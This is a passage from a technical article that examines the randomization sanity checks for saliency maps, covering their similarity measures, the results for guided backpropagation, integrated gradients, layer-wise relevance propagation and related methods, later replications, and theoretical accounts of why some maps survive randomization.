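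The cascade randomizes the network's layers from the top down. Signals travel from the pixels upwards, so a layer's activations stay exactly the same until the cascade reaches that layer or one below it. After the first stage, every trained detector of edges, textures and ears still fires as before. Only the layer that turns those detections into class scores is random, but this makes the network's predictions worthless. A map that stays the same through the early stages therefore does not depend on how the network connects its features to classes, though it may still depend heavily on the features themselves.

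In a second version of the test, the researchers randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else. This isolates the effect of each layer, whereas a change late in the cascade could reflect the combined effect of all the layers randomized so far. The two versions led to similar conclusions.

The researchers repeated both tests on much smaller networks. One had only fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer below, and classified MNIST digits with 98.7% accuracy. Another had two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, and reached 99.2%. They also trained both types on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes.

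### Four measures of similarity

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of how alike two maps are. Two of them are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels and ignores the sizes of their values. If dᵢ is the difference between pixel *i*'s ranks in the two maps, and no pixels tie, then for n pixels

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The researchers computed it once with the signed values and once with absolute values, and the choice can reverse the result. For example, take two maps of four pixels:

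| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained network** | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| **Randomized network** | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 |

Without signs, the maps are identical and the correlation is 1. With signs, the ranks of pixels 2 and 3 differ by two places each, and the correlation falls to 0.2. Heatmaps of the absolute values would look identical, although each of these two pixels counts for the class in one network and against it in the other.

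The other two measures compare the maps as pictures, and the researchers used them only for the ImageNet photographs. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, slides a small window over both maps and compares the average brightness, the contrast and the pattern inside it. For windows x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σₓᵧ, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

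where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The windows were five pixels wide, and identical maps score 1. The last measure uses histograms of oriented gradients. It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions in which brightness changes within each cell, and correlates the two sets of records. It responds to outlines and shapes more than to the values of single pixels.

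To interpret scores near zero, the researchers compared real maps with random noise. Averaged over 50 ImageNet images, the similarity between a map and noise was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures for plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. Two noise images compared with each other scored at most 0.078. High scores are therefore not an artefact of the measures. But comparison with noise is a weak test, because two maps made from the same photograph could resemble each other more than they resemble noise for reasons unrelated to training.

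### Training on shuffled labels

A network with random weights is an odd comparison, since nobody would want its answers explained. The label randomization test uses a trained network instead. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, so that one picture of a 3 might be labeled 7 and another 0. They then trained networks on the shuffled labels until the networks gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images.

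The shape of a 3 does not predict its shuffled label, so the networks could fit the shuffled labels only by memorizing individual images. On new images their accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The researchers computed maps for the same test images from these networks and from networks trained on the true labels. A method that depends on the learned relation between images and labels should give different maps for the two sets of networks.

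The label test is less comprehensive than the weight test. It requires a new training run for each network, and Adebayo and colleagues ran it only on the small networks. MNIST is also an unusual dataset, with thin white strokes on a black background. One conference reviewer asked for more results on ImageNet for this reason. The reviewer also doubted that memorizing images must require different features from classifying them.

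### Results for each method

| Method | Maps after randomizing the weights | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradient** | Change as soon as the top layer is random | Pass |
| **Grad-CAM** | Change as soon as the top layer is random | Pass |
| **Guided backpropagation** | Stay alike while the upper layers become random | Fail |
| **Guided Grad-CAM** | Stay alike while the upper layers become random | Fail |
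| **Gradient times input** | Still show the object, with different signs | Neither |
| **Integrated gradients** | Still show the object, with different signs | Neither |
| **SmoothGrad** | Depend on the method it averages | Neither |

The verdicts are based on both tests. Grad-CAM's formula explains its result on the weight test. In Inception v3, the channel weights αₖ are the weights of the logits layer divided by the number of positions. The first stage of the cascade replaces all the logits weights with random ones, so the map becomes a random mixture of the same activations. Plain gradients also change at once, because the backward pass starts from the randomized layer.

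Guided backpropagation fails the weight test because its maps hardly change when the upper layers are randomized. These layers determine which class the network chooses, so the map can't show a user why it chose "junco" rather than another bird.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In their maps for the junco, the outline of the bird remained visible through many stages of the cascade, and SSIM and the unsigned rank correlation stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. A map showing only the strength of each pixel's attribution would therefore look little changed, even though the signs, which distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it, had been scrambled.

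People who want to know whether a patch of pixels raised or lowered the score need the signs, and the signs these two methods produce do depend on the weights. But many displays show absolute values or use the map only to find the important region. The unsigned comparison is the relevant one for those uses, and there a picture of the bird would appear whether or not the network had been trained.

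On the label test, both methods again produced maps in which the digit was recognizable, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. This is largely because their formulas multiply by the image.

### The companion paper

The weight test first appeared in spring 2018 in a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues). The paper used Inception v3 and two small MNIST networks, with 200 images per dataset. The ImageNet images came from ten varied classes, including banjos and scuba diving. Rank correlation was the only measure, on the grounds that people use an explanation mainly to see which parts of an input matter more than others. The paper did not include the label test.

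Its conclusion was broader than the later paper's. The abstract reports, without excepting any method, that networks with random weights produce explanations visually and numerically similar to those of trained networks. But the results differed by method. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change at any stage. Rank correlations for gradients and integrated gradients fell at first, then stayed surprisingly steady through the middle blocks. Plain gradients changed the most as the cascade approached the lower layers.

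The method that would later pass already stood out in the workshop paper, but the paper's title and abstract treated all local explanations alike. In a reply, *A Note about* (2018), Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, disputed the workshop paper's conclusions. The main paper added the label test, more methods and more measures. It also separated signed from unsigned correlation, and the result for integrated gradients depends on which is used. According to a note now in the workshop paper's abstract, the main paper replaces it and addresses the concerns in the reply.

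### An error in the guided backpropagation maps

The early results for guided backpropagation overstated how insensitive its maps are to the network's weights. A map that stays the same after every weight is randomized can't depend on any of them. The formula makes such independence unlikely, because the lowest layers' filters determine both which ReLUs are active and how the signal spreads back to the pixels.

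A reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps. In one example, Grad-CAM gave the top left corner a value of zero, so multiplying by it should have made that corner zero in the Guided Grad-CAM map, but it did not. The reviewer also pointed out that the submission misdescribed guided backpropagation, and asked whether the code was correct.

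*What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) used guided backpropagation to compare networks, so it repeated the weight test. It found that the maps do depend on the network's parameters, contrary to the 2018 result, and its code was released. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, then confirmed a bug in the original implementation that had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even when the early layers were randomized.

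Guided backpropagation still fails the weight randomization test despite the correction. Sixt and colleagues used a separate implementation on VGG-16, an older and simpler image classifier, and its guided backpropagation maps did not change when they randomized the last layer. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a later paper led by Adebayo, also used VGG-16 but claimed only that the maps are invariant to the weights of higher layers. The evidence supports this narrower claim. Guided backpropagation depends on the features that the lower layers have learned to detect, but hardly on how the upper layers use those features.

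Guided Grad-CAM's failure is less certain. The method multiplies a Grad-CAM map, which passes the test, by a guided backpropagation map, which fails. When the top layer changes, the Grad-CAM map should change, so the product should be zero in different regions. Only the fine lines inside the remaining regions should look the same. If the published maps left out the Grad-CAM part, as the reviewer suspected, they would have failed for the same reason as guided backpropagation and shown nothing more about the combination. Sixt and colleagues did not retest Guided Grad-CAM.

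The bug may also weaken one of the paper's most striking examples. Adebayo and colleagues computed guided backpropagation maps for an X-ray of a child's hand, using an Inception v4 network that estimates bone age. The maps from the trained network and from a network with entirely random weights were virtually indistinguishable. If the same code produced both maps, part of that resemblance may come from the error.

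### Replications on other networks

Sixt and colleagues tested many more methods that alter the backward pass. They used VGG-16, a ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network, with 200 images each, and randomized the layers from last to first as in the original test. Randomizing the last layer sometimes only reversed the sign of a map. To count such a map as unchanged, they compared the original with both the new map and its inverted copy and reported the higher SSIM.

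The methods fell into two clear groups. For most methods with altered backward passes, SSIM on VGG-16 stayed close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had been randomized. This group included guided backpropagation, PatternAttribution and the forms of layer-wise relevance propagation that pass back mainly positive contributions. PatternAttribution had passed the input-shift test of Kindermans and colleagues, so passing one test is weak evidence of passing the other. The remaining methods, including plain gradients, responded to the randomization. DeepLIFT was the only method with an altered backward pass that did so. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50.

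Sixt and colleagues separated the methods into the same two groups with a simpler experiment that didn't alter the network. They compared the map for an image's correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the failing methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In a photograph with a cat and a dog, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel", even though evidence for a cat should look different from evidence for a dog.

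Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found the split result for integrated gradients in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They ran the cascade on an Inception network with the usual version of the method and with a version that left out the final multiplication by the difference between the image and the baseline, leaving an average of gradients. Without the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third stage onwards, and their SSIM with the original maps was almost half that of the usual version.

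Signed rank correlation dropped to about zero after the first stage for both versions and stayed there, so it did not separate them. By this measure alone, the usual version passes the test as easily as the average gradient, even though the multiplication makes a large difference to SSIM. The two results are compatible because the measures detect different things.

The same researchers then tested BERT, a language model, after training it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Both versions of integrated gradients changed when the weights did. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers added up the attributions over that list to get one score per word. Positive and negative attributions partly cancel in this sum, so little of the input's structure remains. A method's result on the weight test therefore depends on the type of input and how the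 user combines the attributions, as well as on the method's formula.

Later papers adapted the tests to new kinds of network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate and label several objects in a picture. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the cascade on HiT, an image classifier whose design yields a saliency map directly. The rank correlation between its original and randomized maps was low, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test can't establish this, because a low correlation shows only that the map depends on the weights, and such a map can still misrepresent how the network uses the image.

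*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* included a study in which participants saw the outputs of several models with their saliency maps and judged whether to recommend each model. They firmly rejected a model whose top layer had been re-initialized because of its wrong labels, and rarely because of its wrong maps. Even when randomization changes a method's maps, users may not notice, or may not know what a correct map would look like.

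### What "independent of the model" covers

The main 2018 paper's abstract says that some existing saliency methods are independent of both the model and the process that generated the data. Later papers often broaden this claim, though *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) keeps the word "some" and names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as examples. Gupta and Arora (2019), who propose a way to help saliency methods pass the tests, write in their abstract that the 2018 paper questioned "many" methods. Kokhlikyan and colleagues write "some" in their introduction, but a page later they cite the 2018 paper for the view that most gradient-based methods resemble edge detectors and don't respond to randomization.

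The 2018 results don't show that most methods fail. Two of the seven methods in the table failed outright. Counting gradient times input and integrated gradients as failures would raise the number to four, but that requires ignoring the signed correlations. The proportion also means little because the methods in the workshop paper were chosen for being easy to implement and taking little compute to run. Adding the methods that Sixt and colleagues tested would increase the share of failures, and adding more variants of the plain gradient would reduce it.

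The tests change a network's weights but keep its architecture (the arrangement of its layers, filters and connections), so a map that survives randomization could still reflect that architecture. One reviewer asked Adebayo and colleagues to replace "properties of the model" with "model parameters". In the published paper, they acknowledge that such a map might contain useful information about the architecture, but say people should use it only when knowledge of the architecture is enough for the task.

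For guided backpropagation, the claim is narrower still and covers only the parameters of the upper layers. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, it applies to the visible pattern of the map but not to its signs. The evidence for independence from the "data generating process" comes only from the label test, which used small networks trained on images of digits and clothes.

The paper calls methods that fail the tests inadequate for tasks that depend on the model or the data, such as debugging a network, finding outliers in the training set or explaining the relationship the network has learned between images and labels. It presents the tests as a first check for new methods and does not intend them as a verdict on existing ones. Their usefulness as a first check also depends on the task the network was trained for. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided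 backpropagation passed a weight randomization test on images built from two separate objects, only one of which determined the label.

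## Why some saliency maps survive randomization

Randomizing a network's weights destroys what it has learned but does not change the image or the saliency method's rules. If those determine most of what a viewer sees, the map will look much the same before and after. Adebayo and colleagues offered two such explanations for their results, one based on multiplying by the image and one based on convolution. Neither fully explains the results for methods that change the rules of backpropagation, such as guided backpropagation and many forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods lose information about the upper layers as they propagate backward through the network.

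### Multiplying by the image

Gradient times input multiplies a term that depends on the network's weights by the pixel's value, which doesn't. Integrated gradients does the same with the pixel's difference from the baseline. To test how much the image affects such a product, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the gradients with two random vectors and multiplied the same ImageNet photograph by each, pixel by pixel. The two products were similar even though the vectors were unrelated. Gradients tend to look like noise, so a method that multiplies them by the input could return mostly the input.

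An example with five pixels shows how this happens:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pixel value** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Trained gradient** | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| **Random gradient** | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Trained product** | 4 | −2.4 | 0.8 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| **Random product** | 3.2 | 2.0 | −1.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

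Without signs, both products rank the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1.0. With signs, pixels 2 and 3 each move three places, and the correlation falls to 0.1. All the agreement between the unsigned maps comes from the pixel values, because the gradients themselves are barely related, with a correlation of 0.2 without signs and −0.3 with them.

The pixel values largely determine the ranking here because they vary more than the gradients do. The largest pixel value is 80 times the smallest, while the largest gradient in the table is little more than twice the smallest, ignoring signs. A random gradient can therefore change a pixel's product by a factor of about two, which is rarely enough to move it past a neighbour in the ranking. If the pixel values had been nearly equal, the gradients would have determined the order.

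Black pixels make the effect much stronger, because their product is zero in any network and two maps of the same image always agree on them. Suppose that four fifths of the pixels are black, roughly as in an MNIST digit, and that the products at the remaining pixels are unrelated. If tied pixels share their average rank, the rank correlation without signs is still about 0.98, so we can learn almost nothing about the network from a nearly perfect unsigned score on such an image. With signs, the correlation is about zero, because the black pixels sit in the middle of the ranking and the others fall on either side at random.

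In photographs, the image still makes the maps alike, but it no longer dominates the gradients. If brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the random gradients follow a normal distribution, the correlation between the logarithms of the two unsigned products of brightness and gradient is only about 0.45.

In the published NIPS (2018) reviews, one of the paper's reviewers raised a similar doubt, arguing that the effect holds mainly for MNIST and is a side effect of a deeper problem, the special role these methods give the value zero. That role makes some sense in MNIST, where zero means there is no stroke, but in a photograph there is no obvious reason to treat black differently from grey or white. The reviewer also asked how the scale of the noise compared with that of the image, expecting strong enough noise to change the rank correlation on ImageNet.

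The scale of the noise matters less than the reviewer supposed, but this also weakens the experiment. Adebayo and colleagues report that the image still dominated as they increased the noise. But if the noise is centred on zero, making it ten times larger multiplies every product of image and noise by ten and leaves the ranking of pixels unchanged, so the increase is no harder a test than the first draw. Noise whose size varied more from pixel to pixel would be a harder test.

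Experiments on real networks give better evidence that multiplying by the input is responsible for the similarity. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues left the multiplication out of integrated gradients, the similarity between the original and randomized maps fell by almost half. The signed results of Adebayo and colleagues also fit this explanation. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlations for plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients coincide throughout the cascading randomization. If the randomized network is equally likely to give a pixel a positive or a negative gradient, agreements and disagreements in sign cancel out, whatever the pixel's value. Multiplying by the image can therefore preserve the sizes of the attributions but cannot restore their signs.

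### The linear model and a slip in the formula

A linear model, f(x) = w·x, shows the same contrast without added noise or hidden layers. Its gradient is w for every image, so if the weights are random, the gradient map is pure noise. Integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so its map is a noisy copy of the image.

The published formula for this case contains a small error. With x̄ as the baseline, Adebayo and colleagues give the result as (x − x̄) × w/2. The correct result is

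A = (x − x̄) × w

The factor of one half comes from differentiating with respect to the final image instead of the point on the path. Integrated gradients uses the derivative of the score with respect to the point on the path, which is w everywhere for a linear model. The published calculation uses αw, where α is the fraction of the path covered so far. This is the derivative with respect to the final image, because moving the final image by 1 moves the point at fraction α by only α. Averaging α from 0 to 1 gives ½.

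The published formula violates completeness. For a single pixel with a value of 2, a weight of 3 and a baseline of 0, the score rises from 0 to 6. The correct formula gives an attribution of 6, but the published one gives 3. This mistake doesn't affect the paper's conclusion, because the map is a product of the weights and the image under both formulas, and halving every entry changes neither the order of the pixels nor how the map looks.

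### Edges from a single random filter

Multiplication by the image can't explain why a map made only from gradients would follow the outlines of objects. For this, Adebayo and colleagues turned to the smallest convolutional network they could analyse. It applies one filter of 3 by 3 weights to a greyscale image, passes the results through ReLUs, and adds them all up to get its output:

l(x) = Σᵢ,ⱼ ReLU(zᵢⱼ), where zᵢⱼ = Σₖ,ₗ wₖₗ xᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ

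Here k and l run over −1, 0 and 1, so zᵢⱼ is the weighted sum of the pixel at (i, j) and its eight neighbours.

To find the gradient, consider what happens when one pixel brightens slightly. Away from the border, the pixel lies in nine overlapping patches and has a different filter weight in each. Brightening it by a small amount changes each patch's sum by that amount times the corresponding weight. If a patch's ReLU is active, the change passes through to the output. If it is inactive, the change stops there. Writing a = 1 for an active unit and a = 0 for an inactive one, the gradient is

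∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ,ₗ wₖₗ aᵢ₋ₖ,ⱼ₋ₗ

The pixel values no longer appear in the formula, so they affect the gradient only by determining which of the nine surrounding units are active. Each unit is either on or off, which gives 512 possible patterns. The gradient map of any photograph can therefore contain at most 512 different values away from the border.

In a flat region, the filter's weighted sum over each patch equals the brightness times the sum of the filter's weights. The units there are therefore all active or all inactive, depending on the sign of the sum of the weights. The gradient is the same at every pixel, whether the region is bright or dark. At an edge, the patches mix light and dark pixels, which can push some of the weighted sums across zero. When that happens, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient.

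The table shows this for a single row of pixels whose brightness jumps from 1 to 5, and for two arbitrary three-weight filters. The row continues unchanged on both sides.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brightness** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Gradient with filter (0.5, −1.2, 0.4)** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gradient with filter (0.9, −0.3, −0.4)** | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

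With the first filter, only the unit centred on pixel 4 is active, with a sum of 0.5 − 1.2 + 2.0 = 1.3, so only the three pixels in its patch have a nonzero gradient. With the second filter, every unit is active except those at pixels 4 and 5. The filters are untrained and have little in common, but both maps are flat away from the edge and uneven next to it. Plotted as absolute values, both would mark the same edge.

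However, a random filter's gradient map shows an edge only if the edge changes which units are active. With the first filter, the unit at pixel 4 becomes active only if the brightness rises by more than 75%, so a fainter edge would not appear in the map. A filter with only positive weights never switches a unit off, so its map is blank even at a sharp edge. These cases support the objection of one NIPS reviewer, who called the paper's analysis of this network "rather hand wavy" and did not find it clear that edges had to appear.

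Another reviewer questioned whether edges in these maps count as a failure. A network with one convolutional layer does little more than detect local contrasts and pool them, so a map full of edges might accurately show how it works. That seems right for this network, but the same map would mislead someone who took it as a sign that the network had learned to recognize the object.

The bigger gap is between this network and a real classifier. Adebayo and colleagues say only that a similar principle may hold when many convolutional layers are stacked. The argument about edges applies to plain gradients, yet in their own experiments plain gradients in Inception v3 change when the weights are randomized. So convolution alone can't be enough to make a map survive.

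Much of the difference comes from the output layer. The one-layer network adds up all its ReLUs with a weight of +1, whereas a classifier's logit rises with some detectors and falls with others. When many filters contribute with random signs, their contributions at an edge partly cancel, and the map looks like noise. Guided backpropagation prevents this cancellation by discarding negative gradients. The one-layer network has none to discard, so guided backpropagation and the plain gradient give the same map. The one-layer network is therefore a better model of guided backpropagation than of the plain gradient in a deep classifier.

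### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector doesn't use a trained network, so neither randomization test would change its output. Adebayo and colleagues use it as an extreme case of a picture that seems to explain a classification but can't. The outline of a bird looks relevant to the label "junco", and a viewer who expects the network to have relied on the bird will take the outline as confirmation.

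"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compares the saliency maps for a photograph with the same photograph multiplied by the output of an edge detector. The pictures look strikingly similar, and the paper concludes that saliency methods mostly use the edges of the image. It suggests that some of these methods may in effect be doing ordinary image processing, such as edge detection, segmentation or noise removal.

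This comparison is visual, and the paper warns elsewhere against relying on visual evidence. All three NIPS reviewers had reservations about it. One noted that the maps were only somewhat similar to the edge detector's output and that the differences might reflect the model. Some maps also highlighted parts of the bird that were not edges. Another reviewer found the resemblance unsurprising, because trained networks also process edges and shapes, and asked for a simple correlation between the maps and the edge detector's output. The correlation would help to show whether a network gives more weight to some edges than others, as it should if it relies more on the bird's beak than on the branch.

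A comparison by Kapishnikov and colleagues gives some support to the warning about viewers. They scored saliency maps against regions that people had marked on photographs, and the plain gradient scored only slightly higher than an edge detector. Objects tend to have more edges than their backgrounds, so a method can find the object most of the time without using the classifier. But the result doesn't show that the gradient map is an edge map, since two maps can get similar scores while highlighting different pixels.

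### Guided backpropagation and image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explain guided backpropagation more exactly in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They argue that the method partly reconstructs the image, and that the reconstruction is unrelated to the network's decision. They trace this to the extra ReLU on the backward pass and to the small patches that convolutional filters cover.

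A first layer with random filters shows the main idea. Let y be one patch of the image, written as a list of numbers, and let w be a filter whose weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The filter's unit is active only if w·y is positive, which means that the filter points at least roughly in the direction of the patch. The filters of the active units vary in every other direction, but those differences are as likely to be positive as negative, so they cancel on average. What remains is the patch itself, scaled to a fixed length:

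average of w × 1[w·y > 0] = y / (√(2π) × |y|)

The photograph activates the random filters that resemble it. Adding those filters together gives back a version of the photograph.

Backpropagation doesn't simply add the active filters, though. It multiplies each one by the gradient v arriving from the layers above. In a random network, v is positive for about half the filters and negative for the other half, and the sum averages out to nothing but noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive values of v. The average is then

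average of v⁺ × w × 1[w·y > 0] = (average of v⁺) × y / (√(2π) × |y|)

where v⁺ equals v if v is positive and zero otherwise, provided that v and w are independent. The upper layers now appear only in a single factor, the average of v⁺. A different class, or a new set of random weights in the upper layers, changes which filters have a positive v. As long as there are many filters, the ones that remain still add up to the same patch. This explains why the maps look alike for different classes and after the upper layers become random.

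It also explains why the maps resemble line drawings. Each patch is divided by its own length, which removes its overall brightness, so a dark flat region comes out the same as a bright flat one. For the row of pixels in the table above, adding up the scaled patches gives

1.73, 1.73, 1.35, 0.91, 2.24, 1.85, 1.73, 1.73

The difference between the dark and bright sides is gone, and only the edge stands out. The recovered picture is sharper than the one from either filter alone, and it no longer depends on which filters the network has.

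Small patches matter because the noise has to cancel in every direction other than that of the patch, so the number of filters needed grows in proportion to the number of values in the patch. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights. A unit connected to a whole image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528, so a network of such units would need about 5,600 times as many of them for an equally clean picture.

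The corrected results for guided backpropagation fit this account well. Randomizing the lower layers distorts the map because those layers contain the filters that redraw the image. But Adebayo and colleagues note in their correction that the map still looks very similar to the input even when every weight is random. The label test also supports this account, because guided backpropagation on a network trained with shuffled labels gave positive values to most of the pixels in an MNIST digit, as a copy of white strokes on a black background would.

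The theory describes averages over random weights, but a trained network's filters are not random, and the gradient reaching a filter may depend on what the filter detects. Some information about the class could therefore survive in the deviations from the average. The experiments on trained networks suggest that these deviations are usually too small for a viewer to notice, but do not rule them out.

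### Products of non-negative matrices

Many forms of layer-wise relevance propagation lose information about the upper layers for another reason. A unit's relevance is the share of the class score that it receives on the way down, and one common rule for dividing it uses only positive contributions. If unit *i* has activation aᵢ and connects to unit *j* above it with weight wᵢⱼ, its relevance is

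Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢ wᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ aₖ wₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit *j* hands its relevance down in proportion to how much each lower unit excited it, and anything that inhibited it gets nothing.

Passing relevance down one layer by this rule multiplies it by a matrix with no negative entries, so passing it down many layers multiplies it by a product of many such matrices. Sixt and colleagues proved that under mild conditions these products approach a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same list of numbers. The relevance that reaches the bottom layer therefore has nearly the same pattern regardless of the relevance assigned at the top.

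An example with two units per layer is enough to show this. Suppose that in every layer, the first unit passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. The table shows the results for two starting points, one with all the relevance in the first unit and one with all of it in the second. The last column gives the cosine of the angle between the two results, which is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way.

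| Layers passed | Start in the first unit | Start in the second unit | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| **1** | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.84 |
| **2** | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.984 |
| **3** | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 0.999 |
| **5** | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 | 0.99999 |

The two starting points could represent evidence for a cat and evidence for a dog. After five layers, their maps differ by about two parts in a thousand. Each layer mixes relevance without subtracting any, so it can only bring the two patterns closer together.

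Sixt and colleagues explain the general case geometrically. The columns of the matrix nearest the image span a cone, and multiplying by another non-negative matrix can only produce mixtures of those columns, which all lie inside the cone. Each further layer narrows the cone until it is practically a single line. The theorem excludes some cases in which the cone wouldn't narrow to a line, such as matrices with a limit in which two columns are at right angles. For example, if each unit passed all its relevance to just one unit below and no two units shared a recipient, the columns would never mix.

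Negative entries can stop the collapse. For example, a layer that turns the relevance (r₁, r₂) into (r₁ − r₂, r₁ + r₂) sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which are still at right angles and remain so after any number of such layers. An ordinary gradient uses the network's positive and negative weights as they are, so it is far more likely to keep two classes distinct.

The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of layers, but real networks have a finite number, so how fast the collapse happens matters as much as whether it would eventually happen. Wide layers speed it up because their positive entries all reinforce the same pattern, while the differences between the entries largely average out. As a rough guide, multiplying once by a 512 by 512 matrix of normally distributed numbers, with the negative ones set to zero, strengthens the common pattern almost eight times as much as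 any other. A few such layers would leave little of what distinguished one class from another.

To measure this in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues introduced a metric called cosine similarity convergence. It propagates two random relevance vectors backward from the same layer and tracks the cosine between them at each layer, much like the last column of the table. A value close to 1 means that the lower layers have removed almost all of the difference between the two vectors. The earlier comparison of finished maps, which gave similarities close to 1 for these methods, showed only that this loss occurs somewhere in the network, while the metric shows at which layers it occurs.

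A rank-one matrix can be written as cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors, so a relevance vector r at the top produces the map c × (γ·r). The vector c sets the map's pattern and depends only on the photograph and the lower layers. The upper layers affect the map only through the single number γ·r, which scales the whole map and can reverse its sign. A display that rescales each map to the same range also discards the map's strength.

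### Methods that escape the collapse

The proof applies most directly to methods that use only positive contributions, including Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backprop and the purely positive form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Other forms of layer-wise relevance propagation also pass back some negative relevance, and PatternAttribution replaces the weights with patterns estimated from data. Their matrices can therefore contain negative entries, which the theorem doesn't strictly cover. Sixt and colleagues nevertheless found that these methods' maps hardly responded to the upper layers, which suggests that a few negative entries don't make a map sensitive to those layers if the positive entries dominate.

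Sixt and colleagues treat guided backpropagation as a different failure. It removes negative gradients at each ReLU but still multiplies by the original filters, which have negative weights. The proof requires non-negative matrices, so it does not apply. Image recovery explains the method's behaviour better. In practice the two failures look much the same, because both produce a map that depends on the photograph and the lower layers.

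DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method in the study whose maps still depended on the upper layers. It uses a convolution's actual weights, including the negative ones, so evidence against a class can cancel evidence for it. The same is true of the form of layer-wise relevance propagation that equals gradient times input in ReLU networks. But both methods multiply by the input or by its difference from a reference, so the image can dominate the size of their attributions even though the upper layers still affect the signs.

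## Does an unchanged map show that a method is inadequate?

Adebayo and colleagues rejected guided backpropagation because of a general argument about invariance. Every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its maps the same. If a task requires the maps to respond to one of those changes, the user can safely reject the method for that task. The 2018 paper gives the example of a network that diagnoses CT scans. If retraining the network on randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same explanations, they never described how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

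For the weight randomization test, the argument needs three premises:

1. A saliency map that helps someone debug or understand a trained network must depend on what the network has learned.
2. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned.
3. The similarity measures show whether the map has changed.

If all three are true and a method's map stays the same, the method is unfit for tasks that depend on the trained network. The main critics accept that a useful map must depend on what the network learned, but they dispute how much of that learning randomization destroys and how well the measures detect a change. They also question whether standard image datasets are suitable for the test.

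The argument is easiest to accept for an edge detector, whose output is identical for every set of weights. Real tests compare a few networks and usually find maps that are similar but not identical. Adebayo and colleagues expect the maps to "differ substantially" but set no threshold. A map might keep the outline of a bird and change only at the beak. That change would barely affect a similarity score for the whole picture, even if the user wanted to know about the beak.

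### Signs, black pixels and magnitudes

Sundararajan and Taly raised the first objection about measurement in *A Note about*, their reply to the workshop version of the test. They looked only at integrated gradients on MNIST digits, and blamed the apparent lack of change on the workshop paper's use of absolute values and its inclusion of black pixels. The zeros that maps share at those pixels raise the rank correlation even between unrelated maps. In a simulation with two lists of random positive numbers, the correlation exceeded 0.8 when only half of the entries were zero in both.

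Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the cascade on 50 digits and compared the maps in three ways:

| Values compared | Rank correlation after randomization |
|---|---|
| **Absolute values, all pixels** | Nearly 1 |
| **Absolute values, non-black pixels only** | About 0.4 |
| **Signed values, all pixels** | 0 |

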